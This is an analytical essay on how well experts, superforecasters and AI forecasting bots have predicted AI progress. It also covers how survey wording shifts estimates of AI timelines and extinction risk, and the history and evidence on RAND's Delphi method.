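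Company leaders look worse when their predictions are judged by strict deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists well-known public predictions. By September, five could be graded, and only one had come true. The other four had all predicted events too early, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The correct one was that an AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, which the superforecasters had thought almost impossible. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are weak evidence. Grading by deadline also ignores the size of the error. A forecaster who always predicts events a year too early would fail every item on such a list, but could still be more useful than one who predicts them ten years too late.

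The AI 2027 scenario, in which AI systems take over their own development within a few years, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the speed the scenario described. By July 2026 they had raised the estimate to about 75%.

### The continuing panel and the state of AI in late 2026

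In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its continuing panel longer-range questions, with results reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). One question defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

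The experts' median date of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, which they give an 80% chance. If the panel does agree, they think it is as likely as not to do so by 2050, so the overall chance by 2050 is 40%. Their upper quartile was 2065, which makes the overall chance by then 60%, so the date with even odds overall is somewhere around 2057.

The question is also about what other panellists will think. The institute itself misdescribed a question of this kind when it launched the panel, and it revised its report and its *Introducing LEAP* post after a blogger, titotal, pointed out the error. A forecast that most panellists will call something AGI is close to a forecast of AGI only if their standards for AGI stay the same.

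The near-term questions went out of date almost at once. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Panellists forecast the longest horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the panel had expected over eight months had arrived in three weeks.

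METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. If the 80% horizon has kept pace since May, it passed eight hours around October 2026. The median expert had given a 50% chance of that happening by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. METR has changed its tasks since May, so this is an extrapolation, but it would have to be very wrong for the panel's median forecast to be right.

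Something similar happened in mathematics. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions with million-dollar prizes, by the end of the year. In November, mathematicians using AI proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

A dissenter can still argue that the forecasts were tested against the wrong target. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates in METR's style with data from OpenAI and Google on the work their own staff give to AI. At 80% success, the benchmark-based time horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research is messier than a test with a checkable answer. Forecasters who were asked about METR's benchmark still underestimated AI's results on it.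 But their error can't be applied directly to forecasts of how soon AI will change the economy, although the revenue forecasts were too low as well.

People with such good records probably did so badly on this subject because they were used to starting from the status quo. That habit usually works in world politics, where most things that could happen within a year don't. But AI benchmarks have been improving at a steady exponential rate, and following that trend means forecasting a number that looks absurd. Theorists made the error too. Ajeya Cotra, who built one of the best-known models of when transformative AI would arrive, underestimated the yearly growth in effective computing power, according to an analysis discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra also came third out of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey, so the error was hardly due to a lack of skill.

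### AI systems as forecasters

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* opened with a disagreement about when AI would match top human forecasters. The statistician Nate Silver had guessed ten to fifteen years and the economist Tyler Cowen one to two, but it took less than one year.

An AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that manages its research. The winning bot in the spring 2026 contest on the forecasting site Metaculus ran several news searches at once, passed the findings to more than one model, and combined the models' answers. Metaculus scored 173 bots, including 62 of its own, on 297 questions. A team of ten professional forecasters also answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their answers so that no bot could copy them.

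The contest's score is a hundred times the difference between two teams' logarithmic scores. In the second quarter of 2025, the best bots were 20 points behind the professionals, meaning that the professionals typically put about 22% more probability on whatever happened. The gap was 1.25 points in spring 2026, or a little over 1%, and 0.26 points that summer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calls the summer gap far too small to tell apart from luck. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, but only four did so in the summer. In September, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, as AFP (October 2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

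The choice of bots mattered as much as their number. A team of the ten bots that had done best on other questions came within 0.26 points of the professionals, while a team of all 274 summer entrants was 12 points behind. The argument for superforecasters is also that forecasters should be chosen by their past accuracy.

Other results are also close to a tie, but more open to dispute. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its own benchmark. It warned that the superforecasters' answers dated from 2024 and that its adjustment for this became less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had stopped competing two years earlier. The objection is sound, though Good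 Judgment sells superforecasts. *The copier line*, a critique of the same benchmark, examined its questions from prediction markets, where forecasters could see the market price. Of 527 human and machine entrants, 442 scored worse than that price and none demonstrably beat it, so much of the skill on those questions is knowing when to keep the market price as the forecast.

Comparisons also go wrong when forecasters answer on different days, because those who answer later have seen more news. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares political scientists with the Metaculus crowd and three AI systems on questions about American democracy. One system answered in mid-June, another in July, and the Metaculus figures date from 11 August.

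Still, good forecasting no longer seems to require a degree in the subject, or even a human forecaster. RAND chose people for their relevant knowledge and hoped that they could forecast. The Good Judgment Project identified good forecasters by their records, and many of them had no special knowledge. An AI forecaster is trained on text about almost every subject, and it can build a record quickly. It takes about 650 questions to distinguish a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.1% from one who gives 1%. A program can answer that many in a day, so the only long wait is for the questions to resolve.

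AI forecasters are no better than people at forecasting AI, the subject where help is most wanted. Alexander's example of the 5% forecast included the best AI forecasters as well as the best humans. The bots' instructions may be one reason. In the prompt for its own bots, Metaculus writes that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is excellent advice for elections, but for AI it builds in the error that superforecasters have been making since 2022. An AI forecaster's estimate of extinction risk also couldn't count as an independent opinion, because the model's training data includes the published p(doom) figures.

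AI systems are also weaker on the conditional questions that policy-makers need answered, such as what would happen to the risk if governments slowed AI development. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier, the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

### From next year's benchmarks to 2100

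So far, there is no sign that accuracy over a few years identifies the people to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's score on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, and all the correlations were close to zero. AI Digest's survey adds a little evidence, because people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate on 2025 as people who expected it later.

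This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck, and everyone in the tournament was already skilled or knowledgeable, so their scores had little room to differ. A real but modest link could easily go undetected. But a link too faint to detect wouldn't help a minister decide whether to believe the AI experts' 3% chance of extinction or the superforecasters' 0.38%.

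Superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that explains little of why their estimate of extinction risk is lower than the experts'. The estimate depends on the chance that very capable AI arrives before 2100 and the chance that it then kills everyone. The continuing panel's superforecasters already gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, the same as its experts, and raising that to 100% would multiply an estimate of extinction by at most 1.25. The gap between the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about eightfold, so most of it must come from different views of what happens after such systems exist. Benchmark scores don't directly measure that.

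If AI arrives in 2030 instead of 2047, people also have less time to learn how to control it, so someone who was wrong about the date may have to raise both parts of the estimate. How much depends on how well companies and governments would use the extra years. That is a political question, and forecasting records on politics are poor. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the AI 2027 authors, that forecast the years up to 2026. The technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't.

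Long-range forecasts also shift with the latest news, as RAND's war estimates did in 1963. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moving their dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier in 2026. Forecasters should change their minds on new evidence, but if a year of news can move a date in both directions, that date is a weak basis for estimates about 2100.

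The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but the result will do almost nothing to settle the two groups' dispute about extinction.

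## Wording the question

Even when a survey's experts are well chosen, its result can depend mostly on how the question was phrased. In RAND's 1964 study, the median date for an item about intelligent machines moved by 35 years after the item was reworded, though the panel's membership also changed. The surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues have run since 2016 from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, give better evidence because they randomly assign AI researchers to different wordings. If the groups are large and their answers differ widely, the wording is almost certainly the reason.

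### The surveys of conference authors

Grace's team surveys people who have recently published at the leading AI conferences. In 2016, 352 of them answered, a response rate of 21%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two waves, with 738 answers in 2022 (17%) and 2,778 in October 2023 (15%). The 2023 wave covered six publication venues instead of two and offered each respondent $50. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid disproportionately attracting people worried about extinction. Grace ran a fourth wave in 2024, but its results were still unpublished in mid-2026, so the newest published figures are from 2023.

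For each milestone, respondents give three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three pairs, then average the curves year by year. The published date is the year the averaged curve reaches 50%, not the date the median researcher gave. If three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50% and the published date is 2040, even though two of the three think the milestone will more likely come later.

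### A year for each probability, or a probability for each year

The main milestone is "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of its arrival to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

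Both formats should give the same forecast, but in 2023 the group that named years put a 50% chance at 2040, while the group that named probabilities put it at 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Naming probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know whether it is more accurate to ask for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year by which it reaches a given probability. The answers may differ because people avoid extremes. Someone who hesitates to write "90%" beside any year will appear to expect slow progress, and someone who hesitates to write "150 years" beside 90% will appear to expect fast progress. RAND's 1964 panels used both formats at different stages, so some of the changes between rounds that Gordon and Helmer attributed to reconsideration may have come from the change of format.

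### Every task or every occupation

Other respondents got a question about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, or be close to it. The dates for a 50% chance were decades apart in every wave:

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
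|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Different people answered the two questions, so nobody had to notice the contradiction.

Some of the gap could reflect a real difference between doing every task and doing every occupation. Connacher Murphy, who works on the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel, has argued that people can reasonably disagree about whether the two are equivalent. A surgeon, for instance, also has to coordinate a team and change plans halfway through an operation. But coordinating and replanning are tasks too. Someone who believed both dates would have to expect that, for about seventy years, machines would outperform people at every task while nobody could build one that did some particular job.

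The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics, their own field. These respondents had just been thinking about the hardest cases, while those asked about tasks had not. The question about tasks also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which the question about occupations did not.

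Splitting an event into named parts tends to raise the total probability people give it, because they mostly forget what a list leaves out. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people to divide 100% among the reasons a car might fail to start. With a full list, people gave 8% to the last entry, "all other problems". When the experimenters removed three causes that together had received 39%, including the ignition, "all other problems" should have risen to 47%, but it rose only to 14%.

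Grace and colleagues also estimated the date in a third way. They asked researchers how far their own area had progressed towards human-level performance since they entered it, and extended that rate in a straight line. At that rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years, or about 2042, which is much closer to the answer about tasks than to the answer about occupations.

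Later writers have made the gap look more sensible than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rightly counts framing effects among the weaknesses of expert surveys. But it describes the earlier milestone using Müller and Bostrom's definition, machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. That is much easier to reach than doing every task, so it would be unsurprising for full automation to come decades later.

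Comparisons between surveys are riskier still. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave its continuing panel a milestone that left out mainly physical jobs and should be easier to reach than Grace's. Yet the experts' median date was 2050, three years later than the median in Grace's survey. The respondents and conditions differed, so the two dates don't show that experts became more cautious.

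### Four ways to ask about extinction

Grace and colleagues asked everyone in the 2023 survey to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person then got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 2024 preprint of the paper lists the answers in detail:

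| Wording | Answers | Median | Mean | Share who said 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming the machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so that outcome can't be more likely through loss of control than through all causes combined. Respondents still gave the narrower question a higher probability. The means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the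 same mistake when they asked people about a fictional woman named Linda. Many thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Naming a cause makes a story easier to imagine, and people mistake that ease for likelihood. The medians, 5% and 10%, exaggerate the effect because most people answer in round numbers.

The first question had the lowest mean, though its answers should have been the highest. People had to assume that the machines would exist, and "extremely bad" covers at least as much as extinction. Perhaps the mean was low because the five outcomes had to add up to 100%, so someone who would say 60% if asked about disaster alone had to take that 60% from the other four outcomes. The median stayed at 5%, since someone who says 5% has to take little from the others.

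The 100-year deadline hardly changed the estimates. Either respondents thought that almost nine tenths of the risk would fall within a century, or they gave the deadline little thought. Answers did vary with the deadline in *Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, where the median chance of extinction from any cause was 1% in 50 years, 5% in 100 and 20% in 500. The last two figures fit together well, since a 5% risk in each of five centuries gives a total risk of about 23%.

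The same wording can also get different answers. In 2019 another team asked 524 authors from two of the same conferences to divide 100% among the same five outcomes, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

### From one in twenty to one in fifteen million

All of these questions asked for a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared percentages with odds, surveying college graduates instead of experts. One group gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and its median was 5%. The other group first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave its answer as "1 in X". Its median was 1 in 15 million. As Bouchard (2025) points out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, the medians differ by a factor of 750,000.

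People treat the answer options as information about what a reasonable answer is. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed this in 1985 by asking Germans how much television they watched. When the scale started at half an hour a day and ended at "more than two and a half hours", 16% said they watched more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% when the scale started at "up to two and a half hours". A scale can also change people's estimates of extinction risk, which they know much less about than their own viewing habits. A 5% chance of extinction looks cautious on a percentage scale but absurdly high next to the chance of being struck by lightning.

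The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it doesn't show which had more effect. It also doesn't show that the smaller number is more accurate. A typical mammal species lasts something like a million years, which would put its chance of dying out before 2100 at around 1 in 13,000. Humans are more numerous and more widely spread than most mammals, which lowers their risk, but they also have nuclear weapons, which raise it. A 1 in 15 million chance of extinction from all causes combined seems much too low, so neither group's median deserves much trust.

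One of the institute's employees, commenting under *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more fluent in probability.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey of researchers more directly. It argues that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if all of them believed the probability was tiny. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave higher estimates than those who had not.

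The first of these arguments is weaker than it looks, because the college graduates apparently did the very thing that is supposed to be unnatural. Grace and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the third, which is that worried people are more likely to have thought a lot about the subject. The argument about large answers is the best. The answer format probably affects researchers much less than the public, but every published wave asked for percentages, so nobody can say how much less.

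The choice of scale also has smaller effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put the first of Grace's extinction questions to an audience at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% bin, compared with 5% for Grace's researchers. The audience had chosen to come to a talk on the subject, which probably explains most of the difference. But the organisers had also replaced the blank with ranges to tick, added a note about "unimpeded" progress, and asked the question more than two years later.

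Bouchard objected to a question on the institute's continuing panel that offered three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow one, AI could do half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard argued that without a scenario for stagnation, panellists would take substantial progress as the minimum. Murphy replied that panellists only had to pick the best match, and that some thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Bouchard is right about survey design, but the scale was not too ambitious, because by METR's measure public models had passed eight-hour software tasks by November 2026.

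### What counts as a catastrophe

Estimates of 3%, 5% and 12% in three reports may differ only because the experts were answering questions about different events. The organisers of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament split the worst outcomes into catastrophe, which kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction, which leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive, as Ezra Karger explained on 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey had used thresholds of a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's results with the institute, 169 people took part, including 80 superforecasters. The medians for catastrophe below come from *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, an introductory article.

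| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 conference participants | At least a million deaths | 2100 | 10% |
| 2008 conference participants | At least a billion deaths | 2100 | 5% |
| 2008 conference participants | Extinction | 2100 | 5% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 12% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
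| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2023 conference authors | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5% |

Estimates can be compared within one study, where either the event or the group of people stays the same. The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters were asked about the same event, so their different estimates of extinction reflect a real disagreement. The AI experts' median for extinction was a quarter of their median for a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, so they thought most such AI catastrophes would leave survivors. The 2008 participants gave 5% to both a billion deaths and extinction, as if they expected any AI that killed a billion people to kill everyone.

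The 5% from the 2023 survey and the tournament experts' 3% can't be compared, because the questions cover different outcomes. The 2023 question includes a permanent loss of human control over the future, even if nobody dies, while only the tournament's catastrophe question includes the death of a tenth of the population followed by recovery. Only extinction falls under both. AI Impacts says it doesn't know how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction, but suspects the share is low because several respondents wrote that they had other outcomes in mind. Other projects, including a 2025 Delphi panel, use a scale of severity instead of a single event, so their answers don't fit into this table.

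People also leave out definitions when they repeat the numbers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that AI researchers estimate "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. Readers can also mistake a share of respondents for a probability. In 2022, 36% of 327 language researchers agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The 36% doesn't measure how likely any of them thought such a catastrophe was.

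### Does averaging the wordings help?

AI Impacts has a reasonable reply to most of this, which is that every wording distorts people's beliefs somehow. It therefore deliberately uses several wordings in its surveys, publishes the differences in the answers, and combines the two date formats with equal weight. If one format pushes dates too early and the other too late, the average should be closer to what researchers believe than either format alone.

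Averaging answers across formats works only if the errors point in opposite directions, which nobody has established for the date formats. It can't remove any upward push from percentages in the extinction questions, because all four ask for percentages. Adding the odds format would not settle the matter either, because the result would depend on the type of average used. The ordinary average of 5% and 1 in 15 million is 2.5%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1 in 17,000.

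Averaging the forecasts for tasks and occupations doesn't help either, and Grace and colleagues sensibly don't do it. The midpoint of 2047 and 2116 is about 2081, which isn't an answer to either question.

AI Impacts makes a different argument about extinction. If the median is 5% for extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, the group must put the chance over all time at 5% or more. Likewise, it must consider the event at least as likely as any narrower version of it. This is correct for people whose probabilities are consistent. But the researchers gave a higher figure to losing control of AI than to the broader event that includes it, so they don't reliably follow the rule on which the argument depends. All four wordings support the modest claim that most AI researchers take the danger seriously, but the answers don't show that researchers put it at 5% rather than 2% or 10%.

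Repeating the same questions is more useful than averaging different ones, because subtracting one survey's results from another's cancels out a constant bias. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast date for every task moved 13 years earlier and the date for every occupation 48 years earlier, so researchers almost certainly came to expect faster progress. But the two dates don't always move in the same direction. Between 2016 and 2022 the date for tasks moved a year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later, though only 97 people answered the occupations question in 2016.

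Scoring the forecasts against what happens would be a better test of the two date formats. Grace and colleagues used both formats for 39 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or building a payment website, and most were given at least a 50% chance of being reached within ten years. As these come due, anyone can check which format came closer. AI researchers as a group have underestimated recent progress, so the format that yields earlier dates will probably score better, but that might be only because its bias toward early dates offsets their bias toward late ones.

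## Anonymous rounds and feedback

The researchers who responded to Grace's surveys each answered once and never saw the others' answers. Members of a Delphi panel answer, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Their second answers may be better informed or merely closer to the rest of the group's.

### Why RAND avoided the meeting

Dalkey thought the case for pooling experts' knowledge through face-to-face discussion was weaker than it sounds. A group has at least as much relevant information as any one member, but it also has at least as much misinformation, and discussion may bring out either. Solomon Asch had already shown in the 1950s that a group can lead people to give wrong answers. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines, an easy task, in groups whose other members were secretly working for him. When the others all gave the same wrong answer, people went along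 with them about a third of the time. The pressure to conform may be greater on a committee discussing nuclear war, where the question is much harder and one member may be a general.

RAND's 1950 study found that groups predicted better than people working alone. That result shows only that pooling answers helps, not that people need to meet, since taking the median also pools their answers. Dalkey wrote that in experiments at RAND and elsewhere, groups that talked usually did worse than the median of their members' separate estimates.

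Answering a questionnaire also takes less effort than attending a conference or writing a paper. In Dalkey's experience, participants accepted the results more readily than a committee's conclusions, and they liked sharing the responsibility. He admitted that a systematic procedure gives the results an air of objectivity that "may or may not be spurious".

### One round at a time

Olaf Helmer, listed in RAND's catalogue as Helmer-Hirschberg, explained in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (1967) that RAND's usual version had four questionnaires. Suppose seven engineers estimate the cost of a new satellite, in millions of dollars, as 20, 40, 50, 60, 90, 150 and 400. The median is 60 and the quartiles are 40 and 150.

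In the second questionnaire, anyone whose estimate is still below 40 or above 150 has to say why. The engineer whose estimate is 400 writes that the others have forgotten the cost of the rocket. The third questionnaire includes this argument, and the others can revise their estimates or explain why the point doesn't matter. The fourth collects any replies and final estimates.

If the argument about the rocket persuades people, the final answers might be 150, 180, 190, 200, 210, 230 and 400. If nobody finds it convincing but everyone drifts towards the middle, they might be 40, 50, 55, 60, 70, 90 and 150. The quartile range shrinks from 110 to 50 in the first case and to 40 in the second. The median rises from 60 to 200 in the first case because the panel learned something, but stays at 60 in the second because it learned nothing. A reader who sees only the narrower range can't tell which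 of these happened.

### Counting bombs

In the early 1950s, Dalkey and Helmer ran the first panel to answer in rounds. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs of roughly Hiroshima size the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The experts' first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their last from 167 to 360, which narrowed the ratio of highest to lowest from 100 to about 2.

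RAND kept the work secret for about ten years. Dalkey and Helmer described it in 1963 in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* and said it aimed to obtain the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

The experimenters gave the panel data that one of the experts had asked for, such as output figures for steel mills. They also passed on considerations that an expert had raised, such as whether the grid could reroute power around a destroyed plant, but tried to leave out that expert's conclusions. Unlike in later panels, the experimenters did not send round the group's median, so the experts could converge on shared facts without a group estimate to move toward.

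This design was in some ways better than the one that replaced it. Its weakness is that people who work from the same facts share the same omissions, and the experimenters controlled what information was circulated. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the experiment showed that a panel's opinions can converge but could not show that they converge on the truth.

### Questions with known answers

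In 1968, Dalkey and five colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could look up. They paid UCLA students to estimate quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965 or the number of women in the Marines at the end of the Second World War. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 students gave about 13,000 answers in ten experiments. The largest first guess for a question was often ten thousand times the smallest.

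Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. Dalkey compared the first two rounds on 220 questions. The median moved closer to the truth on 89, moved further away on 51 and did not change on 80. In each of the eleven groups, at least as many medians improved as got worse, so the overall improvement is unlikely to be due to luck. But the gains were small, and Dalkey called them "not particularly impressive".

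To test whether the students had improved just by answering twice, Dalkey had two groups answer again without any feedback. In one, nine medians improved and nine got worse; in the other, four improved and seven got worse. So a second try alone did not help. Both groups then received feedback and answered a third time. In the first group, six medians improved and six got worse; in the second, nine improved and five got worse. Dalkey described both groups as showing definite improvement, but the first group's even split does not support that.

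The evidence against meetings is weaker still. Dalkey concluded that discussion made estimates less accurate more often than not. In one experiment, two groups of five answered some questions by questionnaire and others by discussion, and the questionnaire was more accurate in 13 of 20 comparisons. If the two methods were equally accurate, the questionnaire would do at least that well 13% of the time by chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered by questionnaire, saw the group's figures, answered again, and then talked in twos and threes. Feedback improved eight medians and worsened four. The discussion that followed improved nine and worsened eight, which is little evidence of harm.

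Robert Campbell's thesis on business forecasting had a clearer result. Teams using Delphi beat teams using any method they liked on 13 of 16 economic measures and lost on two. When Campbell then had the teams meet and discuss some of the measures, the Delphi teams' forecasts got worse in seven of nine cases, while the other teams' forecasts improved in six of nine. These are few cases, but they suggest that discussion improves forecasts when people have not yet pooled what they know and makes them worse afterwards.

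Feeding back reasons did not help either. A group that wrote and read explanations improved no more than a control group that did not. The Soviet bomb panel had received facts, whereas these reasons were, as Dalkey noted, only more opinions. He suggested that new facts might work better.

### The pull of the median

Dalkey also found that the further a student's first answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it, and the bigger the change. Distance from the truth had a similar but much weaker effect. Of two students equally far from the median, the one further from the truth tended to move more. Dalkey compared the median and the true answer to two forces pulling on each student.

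Feedback can move a group's average closer to the truth even if nobody learns anything about the subject. Part of the explanation is that the students who kept their first answers, whom Dalkey called holdouts, were more accurate on average than those who changed theirs. Suppose the true answer is 30, half the group holds out at 40, and the other half starts at 80. The group's average is 60. If the second half moves halfway to that average, to 70, the new average is 55, which is closer to the true answer.

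This works only when the people who hold out are better informed. If the half at 80 had held out while the half at 40 moved to 50, the average would have risen to 65 and the group's estimate would have been worse. On almanac questions, better informed people are probably more likely to hold out, since someone who half remembers a figure has a reason to stick to it. On the chance of an AI catastrophe, people may hold out because they know more, because they have stated their number in public, or because they dislike changing their minds.

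Dalkey's most important result is that feedback narrowed the spread of answers much more than it reduced their error. In the first round, a wider spread went with a proportionally larger average error, so disagreement was a rough warning of inaccuracy. In the second round, the same spread went with a larger error than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the students had converged too much. Further rounds can make this worse. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that the spread usually keeps falling, but in the experiment with groups of five, the answers were most accurate in round two and then became less accurate.

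As one remedy, he proposed telling each person only where they stood in the group, such as at the 80th percentile, so that they had no central number to aim for. He also suspected that a group with an accurate first answer should stop there, because almost any change would make it worse.

Much of this may not carry over to forecasting. Dalkey picked almanac questions because students would not know the answers but would know something relevant. Someone estimating the number of telephones in Africa has a rough idea of the continent's population and wealth, and a group can combine such partial knowledge. Forecasters may have little of it to combine when asked whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Feedback would then move their estimates toward the median as strongly as ever, but hardly toward the truth. This may have happened in 1964, when RAND's panel on automation narrowed its range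 of dates for a machine with a high IQ and left the right answer outside it.

The students also did best with about 30 seconds per question and got worse with more time. Dalkey warned against applying that finding to harder estimates. He saw some support for the method in other experiments with real short-range predictions, which had produced similar spreads and convergence, but he wanted better-controlled tests.

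### Sackman's attack and the replies

By 1974, organisations had published hundreds of Delphi studies. Sackman examined about 150 of them for RAND and compared their methods with the professional standards that psychologists used for questionnaires and experiments. He judged that the agreement they reported was "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". The procedure makes such agreement easy, because a panellist whose estimate falls outside the quartiles has to write an explanation and can avoid doing so by moving inside them.

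His other main criticism was that nobody had checked the forecasts against outside evidence, so their accuracy was necessarily suspect. He also complained that questions were vague, that complicated matters got snap judgements, that experts' answers were often no different from those of lay people, and that raw opinion was presented as systematic prediction.

Dalkey's data fit the charge of suggestion well. The charge about validation is fair for the published forecasts but less so for the method, which Dalkey had tested on questions with known answers. Sackman had not read most of the applications, and he acknowledged that he had not proved them unreliable. He also did not compare Delphi with rivals such as extending trends. He wanted people to use rigorous questionnaires instead, but even a well-designed questionnaire would not let anyone in 1974 check a forecast for 2000.

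Joseph Coates replied in 1975 that Sackman had missed the point, because Delphi was a way to deliberate about matters on which nobody had scientific knowledge. But if Delphi is only for deliberation, its medians and quartiles only record what the panel said, and nobody should use them as estimates. In the same year P. G. Goldschmidt objected that bad studies don't discredit the method itself. He had a point, but it left open whether good studies forecast well.

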